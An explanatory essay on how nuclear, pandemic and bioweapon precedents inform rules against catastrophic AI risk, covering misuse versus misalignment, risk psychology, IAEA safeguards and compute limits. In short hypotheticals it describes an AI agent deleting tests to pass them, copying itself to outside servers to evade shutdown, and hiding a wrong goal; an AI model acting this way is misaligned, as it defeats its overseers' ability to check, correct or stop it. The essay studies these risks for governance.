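# Nuclear, pandemic and bioweapon disasters as models for frontier AI catastrophic-risk rules

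## Misuse, misalignment and how a past disaster can shape a rule

Governments and companies have begun to write rules against catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, although no AI system has yet caused one on the scale of Hiroshima or COVID-19. Many of the people who draft or argue for these rules reason from older disasters involving nuclear weapons, pandemics, and the biological weapons that states and sects have tried to build. The best-known example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. Its signatories placed reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" among the world's priorities, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

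Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed the statement, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head those companies. Some signatories came from the fields the statement uses for comparison, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Leaders of Meta did not sign, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted. In the same release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for talks like those "nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb", and recalled how little attention the public had paid to pandemics before COVID-19. The Center's headline went further than the statement by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", when the signatories had agreed only that it deserved priority beside nuclear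 war. The signatories did not explain in the statement how AI would cause extinction or whether a person would have to intend it.

Most safety rules draw on a record of evidence, such as crashes in aviation or trials and side effects for drugs. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so people who write rules against them rely on theory, tests of current models, and events in other fields that look similar enough. Theory and tests can show that a danger is possible, but they help much less in judging how bad it could get or what sort of institution could contain it, so people tend to look to precedents for those questions. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found that writers often justify the comparison by the size of the possible harm.

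### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Some writers include danger in the definition. Hatz, for example, reserves the term for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, as when someone who wants to start an epidemic asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a demonstration of how little effort misuse can take. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxic molecules instead of penalizing them. The system did as they intended, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX.

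Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Nobody misused the agent, and the harm is small, but the same fault could do much more harm in a far more capable system with more access to the world.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself to outside servers and keep working after its operators shut down the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that experts disagree widely about the odds. Some find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough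 to deserve attention given how severe they could be.

People often conflate misalignment with loss of control, because misalignment is the main feared cause of losing control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) separates them with a two-by-two grid. If an AI system behaves badly while people still control it, they can modify it. If people have lost control of a system that happens to behave well, they have given up their agency but may still avoid harm. In this scheme, only the combination of bad behavior and no control is catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which, roughly, people hand over so much to AI systems that they stop overseeing them. Active loss of control can also involve misuse, if a person designed or instructed the system to undermine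 control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the term to people losing control of existing institutions as AI makes the world around them harder to manage.

To misuse and misalignment, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds mistakes, which ordinary testing can mostly catch, and structural risks, which arise among many actors with no single one at fault. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas.) According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 international report classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with unreliability, and puts malicious use in a separate category.

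Some cases have features of both misuse and misalignment. A misaligned model with a reason to get rid of people might itself use a pathogen, as a terrorist would, without any person intending the attack. How much a rule helps in this case depends on which step toward the attack it targets. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, which could stop the model as well as the terrorist, since both need the material. Testing how much a model knows about pathogens is informative about both threats. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests from users does much less against a misaligned model, because no user is making a request. Another such case is the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, which Hendrycks and his coauthors count as malicious use even though it leads to a loss of control.

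### Borrowed images and borrowed designs

A past disaster can shape an AI rule in two ways. People can use the disaster to make a future AI harm easy to picture (a borrowed image), or they can copy or adapt an institution or rule from another field (a borrowed design). They often do both, as when they propose an AI counterpart to the international control of atomic energy, but either can occur without the other.

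The 2023 statement names pandemics and nuclear war but proposes no institution. Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on malicious use with the sect Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Their remedies include limits on access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers, neither of which depends on the details of that attack. They explain in an early footnote that they use "imagery, stories, and a simplified style" because they are writing for a wide audience.

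AI rules can also borrow designs from nuclear regulation without invoking a disaster. One proposal in Hatz's review adopts the principle of "affirmative safety" from nuclear power regulation. It would require a developer to show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Other authors adapt controls on uranium and plutonium to advanced computer chips, while conceding that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ greatly, for instance by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

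The distinction matters because the image of a past disaster includes whoever caused it. Aum Shinrikyo had members and a motive, so a reader who pictures an AI catastrophe through that attack will picture a person behind it. A risk threshold has no culprit, so a regulator could set one for misuse and another for misalignment. Some designs are still aimed at a particular kind of cause. Nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons, exist because somebody might divert it, while reactor safety rules are mostly about accidents. A rule-writer who borrows from the nuclear industry could therefore end up focusing on deliberate misuse or on accidents, depending on which design they copy.

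### Why some dangers come to mind more easily

The suspicion that an image of a disaster can distort a rule rests on a body of psychological research, starting with work on the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, gave this name to people's tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The heuristic usually works well, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

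In one of their experiments, people listened to a recorded list of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Some listeners wrote down as many names as they could, recalling on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Those names were easier to recall, which led listeners to overestimate how many there were.

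The same thing seems to happen with real dangers. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, probably because murders get talked about more, though it was half as common.

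People have no past AI catastrophe to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people build a story that leads from the present to the event and judge the odds by how easily the story comes. If no story comes, the event seems impossible. People prefer simple stories in which few things change, and once they have a compelling one, they find it hard to think of others. This part of the paper is speculation with no experiment of its own, but it draws on Robert Kates's 1962 study of flood plains. Kates called the people there "very much prisoners of their experience" and found that recent floods limited the size of the losses managers thought worth worrying about.

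The availability heuristic predicts that rule-writers will underrate a danger with no past example until someone supplies a story, and that their rules will then fit that story, including its scale. A story about a terrorist using a chatbot is shorter and more familiar than one about a model that picks up a wrong goal in training, hides it and acts on it months later, which would favor rules about misuse. However, experiments with lists of names are weak evidence about how legislatures behave. Tversky and Kahneman also observed that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make one seem likelier, and the many films about rogue machines may do the same for misalignment.

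In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether the risk is voluntary, controllable or new. The ratings fell mostly along two scales. One was dread, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other was how unknown a hazard is, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it, whereas experts' ratings of risk followed expected deaths per year. Slovic also argued that an accident can do damage far beyond its victims if people read it as a sign of worse to come. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor transformed the prospects of nuclear power, although it killed nobody.

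A risk can score high on the qualities in Slovic's surveys without a precedent. Losing control of an AI system would score high on almost all of them, and so would an engineered pandemic. His work therefore gives no clear reason to expect rules that prioritize misuse over misalignment. It predicts public pressure for strict rules on both, and an outsized reaction to the first small incident that looks like a warning.

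Both accounts are about what happens in one person's mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how the fear spreads between people. A striking event gets people talking, which makes the danger easier to bring to mind. It then seems likelier, so more people talk about it. Some join in because they assume the others know something. Others keep their doubts to themselves for fear of losing approval, so people who join later never hear the case against the danger. Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, call this loop an availability cascade and the people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

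Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Alarming newspaper stories appeared in 1978, and resident Lois Gibbs organized her neighbors. New York's governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980 an expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings made little difference. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion over five years for cleaning up waste sites. Federal officials had been drafting such a law before the story broke, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the scare crucial to getting it passed. They think nobody has shown that the site posed a significant risk. They also admit in a footnote that they are using a vivid story themselves to persuade readers of how powerful such stories are.

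If a cascade generally needs a salient event to set it off, a danger with no past example is likely to go unregulated, however real it is, unless someone compares it to a past event of another kind. Kuran and Sunstein describe this happening at Love Canal, which commentators likened to Vietnam. People then judged the new danger partly by its resemblance to the old one. Kuran and Sunstein also think chance plays a large part. Of two risks that experts consider equivalent, one may be tightly regulated while the public treats the other as "part of normal life".

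The 2023 statement looks a lot like an attempt to start such a cascade. The Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, so it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. The organizers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of views that people can express without seeming extreme. Kuran and Sunstein would not necessarily object, because they credit such campaigns with breaking silences about real problems as well as with spreading false alarms.

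In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks listed malicious use among the immediate risks of AI and treated the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence separately. He mentioned the atomic bomb and COVID-19 mainly to warn about the existential risk, so in 2023, at least, these comparisons were not about misuse in particular.

### Three claims inside one charge

That fits poorly with the criticism that using past disasters as models steers attention toward people who misuse AI and away from AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, although the psychology makes this criticism plausible. The criticism combines three claims, any of which could be true while another is false.

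One claim is that the rules focus more on misuse than on misalignment. This can be checked by reading which harms trigger a duty, what tests a developer has to run, and what follows if a model does badly. There are some signs that it is true. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cybersecurity and CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), while South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* shows a similar split within Google DeepMind. As of April 2025, the company put its strategy against misuse into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework, a published policy with tests and protections, whereas its strategy against misalignment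 began with research on how to oversee AI systems. Any count of the rules also has to decide how to classify border cases. For example, a rule that applies whenever a model *could* help to make a pathogen, regardless of who or what makes it, covers some misalignment without mentioning it.

Another claim is that the borrowed disasters caused the rules to be lopsided, but other factors could explain this. Testers can measure whether a novice gets further with a model than without one, but they have no equally direct test for a model's hidden goals. Governments already had offices for biological weapons before anyone worried about chatbots. Legislators may also side with the experts who find loss of control implausible. Researchers could test these explanations by checking what drafters cited, what they had proposed before the comparison became popular, and whether places with the same images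 of disaster ended up with the same rules. The American and Korean institutes provide a little evidence on the last question. Officials in both countries know about Hiroshima and lived through COVID-19, yet the institutes' mandates differ, so the images cannot be the whole explanation.

The remaining claim is that protection against misalignment suffers as a result. This assumes that attention is scarce and that work on one danger does little for the other. If attention is scarce, concern about misalignment can also displace other work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* warns that overestimating loss of control could pull regulators away from harms that are more immediate and easier to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic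 misuse, since a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. Moving effort from misuse to alignment could therefore make misuse more likely. But their remedies for misuse include AI control methods, which limit what a system can do even if its goals are bad, and these also guard against a misaligned model. So a long list of misuse rules is weak evidence that protection against misalignment has suffered. Better evidence would be a specific protection against misalignment that rule-writers considered and dropped, or never funded, because misuse came first.

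## Hiroshima and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and dozens of other things. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) says the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one. It provides an example of disaster, the destruction of Hiroshima, and a model for oversight, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs.

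In the shock after Hiroshima, governments discussed a plan to control the bomb, but it failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded twelve years after the bombing, and part of its job was to promote nuclear energy. It was therefore not simply a response to the bomb's destructiveness, as people often assume.

### From Hiroshima to Atoms for Peace

In August 1945 the United States dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that the danger of nuclear weapons was known and quantifiable from early on, and that fear of nuclear war was a key reason for founding the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

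Some people saw the danger before the bombing, including the physicist Niels Bohr, who appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control. After the war, the US government took up the idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, and that June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. Under all of these proposals, as Hatz summarizes them, countries would surrender the technology to an international organization that would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity.

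Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers wanted an international body to own all uranium plants, which is far more than the IAEA does today. They did not think inspection would be enough, because a country with its own plants could turn them to weapons. If the international body owned them all, the mere discovery of a national plant would be a warning.

Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. In another, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe also blame the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. They still regard 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed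 ideas that would normally have looked naive.

The Soviet Union had already had the bomb for four years when President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. He proposed an agency that would help countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them. The agency's statute requires it to promote nuclear energy for "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

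The IAEA issued its first rules for nuclear safeguards only in 1961. The broad inspections most people now associate with it came later, under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, that treaty became possible once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from stopping others from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

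Even after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, countries were not united enough to adopt the Baruch Plan. This complicates the contrast that several scholars in Hatz's review draw between a unified response to Hiroshima and today's disagreement about AI risk. An AI disaster might likewise make radical proposals respectable for a few years without producing an agreement.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, also offered most countries help they wanted with civilian nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also covers, copies this bargain. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. The offer may be less tempting than a reactor was in the 1950s, since people almost anywhere can already download capable models. Access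 to large numbers of advanced chips would be worth more, but letting a group of rich countries decide who gets them would invite the complaint many governments make about the nuclear system, that it divides the world into haves and have-nots.

### How inspectors check for missing material

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT signs an agreement covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including any it fails to declare. Verification works much like a financial audit.

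IAEA safeguards start with a government declaring what nuclear material it has and where. It also sends the IAEA the designs of its plants, including their layout and how material flows through them. For a new plant, it should send the designs before any nuclear material arrives, so that inspectors can decide where to take their measurements.

Plant operators then keep accounts. Over a set period, the opening stock plus whatever came in or was produced, minus whatever left, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors call any gap "material unaccounted for":

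material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 190. It should have 510 left. If inspectors measure 507, three kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken them, but they may also be stuck in pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, the recorded and measured amounts never match perfectly.

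Inspectors visit to compare a plant's records with the material there. They count and measure items, take samples for analysis, and check seals and surveillance cameras. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists some of the ways a government might deceive them, such as falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant during the inspection, or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies.

The IAEA's threshold for treating missing nuclear material as an emergency is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the uranium further.

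Inspectors also need to know how quickly someone could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These times help determine how often inspectors have to visit. The system has to catch both a government that takes 8 kilograms of plutonium at once and one that takes a kilogram a month for eight months.

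The figures reflect money and politics as well as physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change to the number sets off a political fight among its member states. Moore also rejects the common descriptions of the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb or roughly the amount in one.

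### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Twice a year, inspectors checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility at its Tuwaitha nuclear research center. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The press had speculated for years about what else was going on there, but the agency had no hard information.

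After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had an advanced nuclear weapons program. Chen Zak recounts in a research paper for the Washington Institute, a think tank, that the country had appeared to comply fully. Inspectors had been checking the records they were shown, which could be entirely consistent while other plants operated elsewhere. North Korea caused further alarm in 1993, when it refused a special inspection of discrepancies in its declaration and threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

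The IAEA responded that year with Programme 93+2, a plan to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of its measures fitted within existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, which the agency sought through the Additional Protocol of May 1997. Countries that adopt the protocol must provide more information, including about uranium mines, and give inspectors wider access. The protocol is voluntary, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*, although the IAEA urges countries to adopt it. Since the 1990s the agency has increasingly assessed each country's nuclear activities as a whole rather than plant by plant.

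Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. They credit the agency with helping to reverse most of the violations it found, except in North Korea, and in 2023 they counted Iran among the successes "thus far". Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, is less positive about Iran. Whistleblowers, not inspectors, exposed the secret program that Iran began around the turn of the century. The IAEA then confirmed a violation and reported it to the UN Security Council, but it had no power to impose penalties. Sanctions led to negotiations and a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States abandoned it two years later.

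By September 2026, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had left Iran. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its annual conference that they had done no checks on the ground there for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June, as reported in Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would also depend on the great powers and on the consent of the countries it inspects.

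### Proposals for an AI agency

The idea of an IAEA for AI spread in 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed one in the blog post *Governance of superintelligence*, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea of a similar agency that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also cited the IAEA as an example when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb.

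Wasil describes the usual proposal as a body that would set and monitor safety standards and spread the benefits of AI around the world. In some versions, it would also track advanced chips and verify what people use them for, as the IAEA does with uranium. The parts of the nuclear and AI systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
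| Significant quantity | A limit on training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model |
| Declarations and material accounts | Registers of chips and reports of large training runs |
| Visits to nuclear plants | Inspections of data centers |
| Search for undeclared plants | Search for hidden data centers |

Inspections roughly similar to site visits may happen without a treaty. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a plan in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several outside organizations in the company. They would have access to systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and would verify safety practices and report incidents. They would see how the company builds and oversees its models, which an inspector who only counted chips would not. But Anthropic would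 be admitting them voluntarily, whereas a country under nuclear safeguards is legally required to admit inspectors.

Politicians and diplomats continued to compare AI to nuclear weapons in 2026. In September, Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, called for governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). She warned that a third world war would involve both technologies, and she wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). In November, Guterres pressed countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

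Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in July that he was no great supporter of "what some call AI governance", in an interview published as RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). He thinks the field is too complex for anyone to follow what is happening in Russia, China and the United States at once, let alone govern it. But he favors some common criteria and would work directly with the leading companies to get minimum guarantees, as his agency works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

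### Kilograms and operations

The comparison between chips and uranium has some merit. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and a frontier model needs a great many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues, whose work on controlling compute Hatz reviews, see this concentrated supply chain as the main advantage of regulating hardware. Data and algorithms cannot be controlled in the same way. The researchers concede that chips are hard to detect and that anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it, which is not possible with nuclear material.

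Counting chips also reveals less than counting uranium or plutonium, because plutonium has to leave the storeroom to be made into a bomb, while chips are all still there after a training run. An inspector who counts 30,000 chips in January and the same 30,000 in June has learned nothing about how they were used in between.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. A company could reach that total with 29,000 chips in 100 days or 2,900 chips in 1,000 days. The inspector therefore has to verify how the chips are used over time, which is closer to monitoring a reactor's operation than to weighing its fuel. This requires reading logs or installing a device that records the chips' work.

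SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold resembles the IAEA's "significant quantity", since regulators can state it as a number without knowing in advance what the model can do. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer operations, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

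The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium has not become outdated in this way. The IAEA's current figures for enriched uranium go back at least to its first glossary, in 1980. Skilled designers need less material than beginners, which helps to explain why the American and international figures for plutonium differ, but only by a factor of two. With AI, the amount of computing power that a developer needs for a given result keeps falling.

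Suppose that developing a dangerous AI ability takes 10^26 computing operations this year, and that better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of three every year. After four years, a developer would need about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or 81 times fewer. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, the quantity that concerns inspectors would shrink from 8 kilograms to about 100 grams. The IAEA, which already struggles to pay for its inspections, would have to search for smaller amounts in more places each year.

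The factor of three is only an illustration, but it is close to Vladimir Nesov's guess about the gains of 2026 in a LessWrong thread on Kaplan's figures. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) started the thread by calling the figures "really bad news" for treaties that rely on checking compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may be among the exceptions that used more than 10^26. If they are, a limit might still catch the models that matter most.

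The worked comparison is a stronger argument against a fixed compute limit than against compute limits in general. A regulator could lower the limit every year, but it would then cover more and more developers who are doing nothing unusual. The regulator could also measure something other than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on "pretraining loss" and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

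A limit like this would adjust automatically to better algorithms, because it applies to the model's performance rather than the inputs to its training. But, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. An inspector would also need the developer's cooperation to measure the loss. Both men wanted to keep development within what people can understand and oversee, and Kaplan wrote that companies must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. Their proposed counterpart to the significant quantity therefore mainly addresses loss of control.

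### Critics of the comparison

Afina and Lewis object to the comparison with nuclear weapons as well as to an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. They argue that the destructive power of nuclear weapons was clear by August 1945, whereas in 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic or existential risk. They say talk of such a risk was drawing attention away from existing harms, especially to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups. They still favor gathering evidence on the larger dangers step by step, through an international body modeled on the UN's climate panel. For AI products, they suggest staged releases and audits like those used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

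*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. The leading ones come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Open models that are nearly as good as the best would weaken the cartel further, since few users need the very best.

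Critics also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas AI's strategic value rises by degrees. This makes it harder to say what an AI agency would be preventing. The exception would be a future superintelligence that gave its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else, which the critics consider possible but unproven. OpenAI's 2023 proposal was about this exceptional case.

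Both critiques refer to the FDA, whose approach also has a gap. A regulator that tests products before release can catch misuse and many accidents among the public. It would do less about an AI system that escapes its developer's control during training or internal use, before anyone has submitted it for approval. The FDA was not designed for this risk because drugs do not cause harm while they sit in the laboratory.

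Gibbons worries that the nuclear comparison also encourages racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People therefore use the same history to argue both for an inspectorate and for winning the race. Boudreaux and colleagues would add that these two aims conflict, because rivals won't trust a system of control that locks in one country's lead.

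She criticizes the nuclear comparison but finds one part of it useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But she places the harm after release, "when individuals use deployed models for malicious ends at scale", and her examples, from biological weapons to a takeover of the internet, are things that malicious people might do with the model. In this passage, at least, she describes AI danger as misuse and draws little on Hiroshima to do so.

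*Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, proposes nuclear winter instead of nuclear war as an analogy for AI, because it sees AI as disrupting society through uncertain and complicated chains of effects. Its examples are disinformation, polarization and synthetic media. A reader who started from this analogy would probably think less about a single villain or extinction.

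### The case for keeping it

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can help even where the two fields differ, which is also a reply to these critics. Writers look to nuclear history for something to copy, but they also use it to borrow concepts, learn from failures and get ambitious ideas considered.

Nuclear concepts may need a lot of alteration before they apply to AI. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Countries would deter one another from a solo bid for superintelligence because each could sabotage the data centers a rival needed. Chips need not resemble uranium for this to apply, but each country would have to notice a rival's bid in time, which brings back some of the problems of inspection.

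Toby Ord studied how well the Manhattan Project kept its secrets. Soviet spies infiltrated it despite its extraordinary security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals who had obtained the key ideas would be close behind and leave them little time for it.

The Baruch Plan also makes it easier to propose ideas that would otherwise sound absurd. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, arguing that new technologies may again need solutions on that scale. They also suggest an "NPT+", under which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, accept norms on its use and share the benefits. Hatz presents such designs partly as a way to rely less on highly invasive inspections.

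This answers the charge that the comparison is worthless, but leaves much of the critics' case unanswered. Hatz agrees with them that most studies of an IAEA for AI stress its limits, and that nobody should simply copy it. In one of the more optimistic studies in the review, Mauricio Baker argues that inspectors could make verification no harder than it has been for nuclear treaties that coped with it. Inspectors would have to concentrate on chips, and governments would have to develop the methods in advance. Given Kaplan's figures, this is harder than it looked when Baker wrote in 2023. A useful comparison can also mislead people about where the danger comes from, whether or not chips resemble uranium.

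### What the inspectors are looking for

The bombing of Hiroshima was deliberate. A government built a weapon and decided to use it, and the weapon worked as designed. IAEA inspectors also look for deliberate acts, by governments that cheat. The concealment methods on their list are all things that people do, and the agency hopes that the risk of early detection will deter governments. The agency uses "misuse" as a technical term for secretly making nuclear material in a declared plant, for example by putting uranium into a reactor to produce plutonium. The word has a broader meaning in AI policy, which would cover nearly everything the inspectors look for.

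IAEA inspectors do not have to prove what anyone intended. If a country bound by a comprehensive safeguards agreement removes material from peaceful activities for "purposes unknown", the IAEA counts that as diversion. When analysts map the routes by which a country could get material for a bomb, they do not judge whether it wants one. Compute accounting could also work without judging intent. If inspectors found in the logs that thousands of chips had run a large job nobody could explain, they would want to know why, whether an employee had started it or an AI agent had done so on its own.

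The harder case is a company that follows every rule but trains a misaligned model by mistake. It has declared its chips, reported the training run and opened its data center, so inspectors correctly find nothing missing. An audit designed to detect diversion cannot detect this danger because it comes from the declared activity itself.

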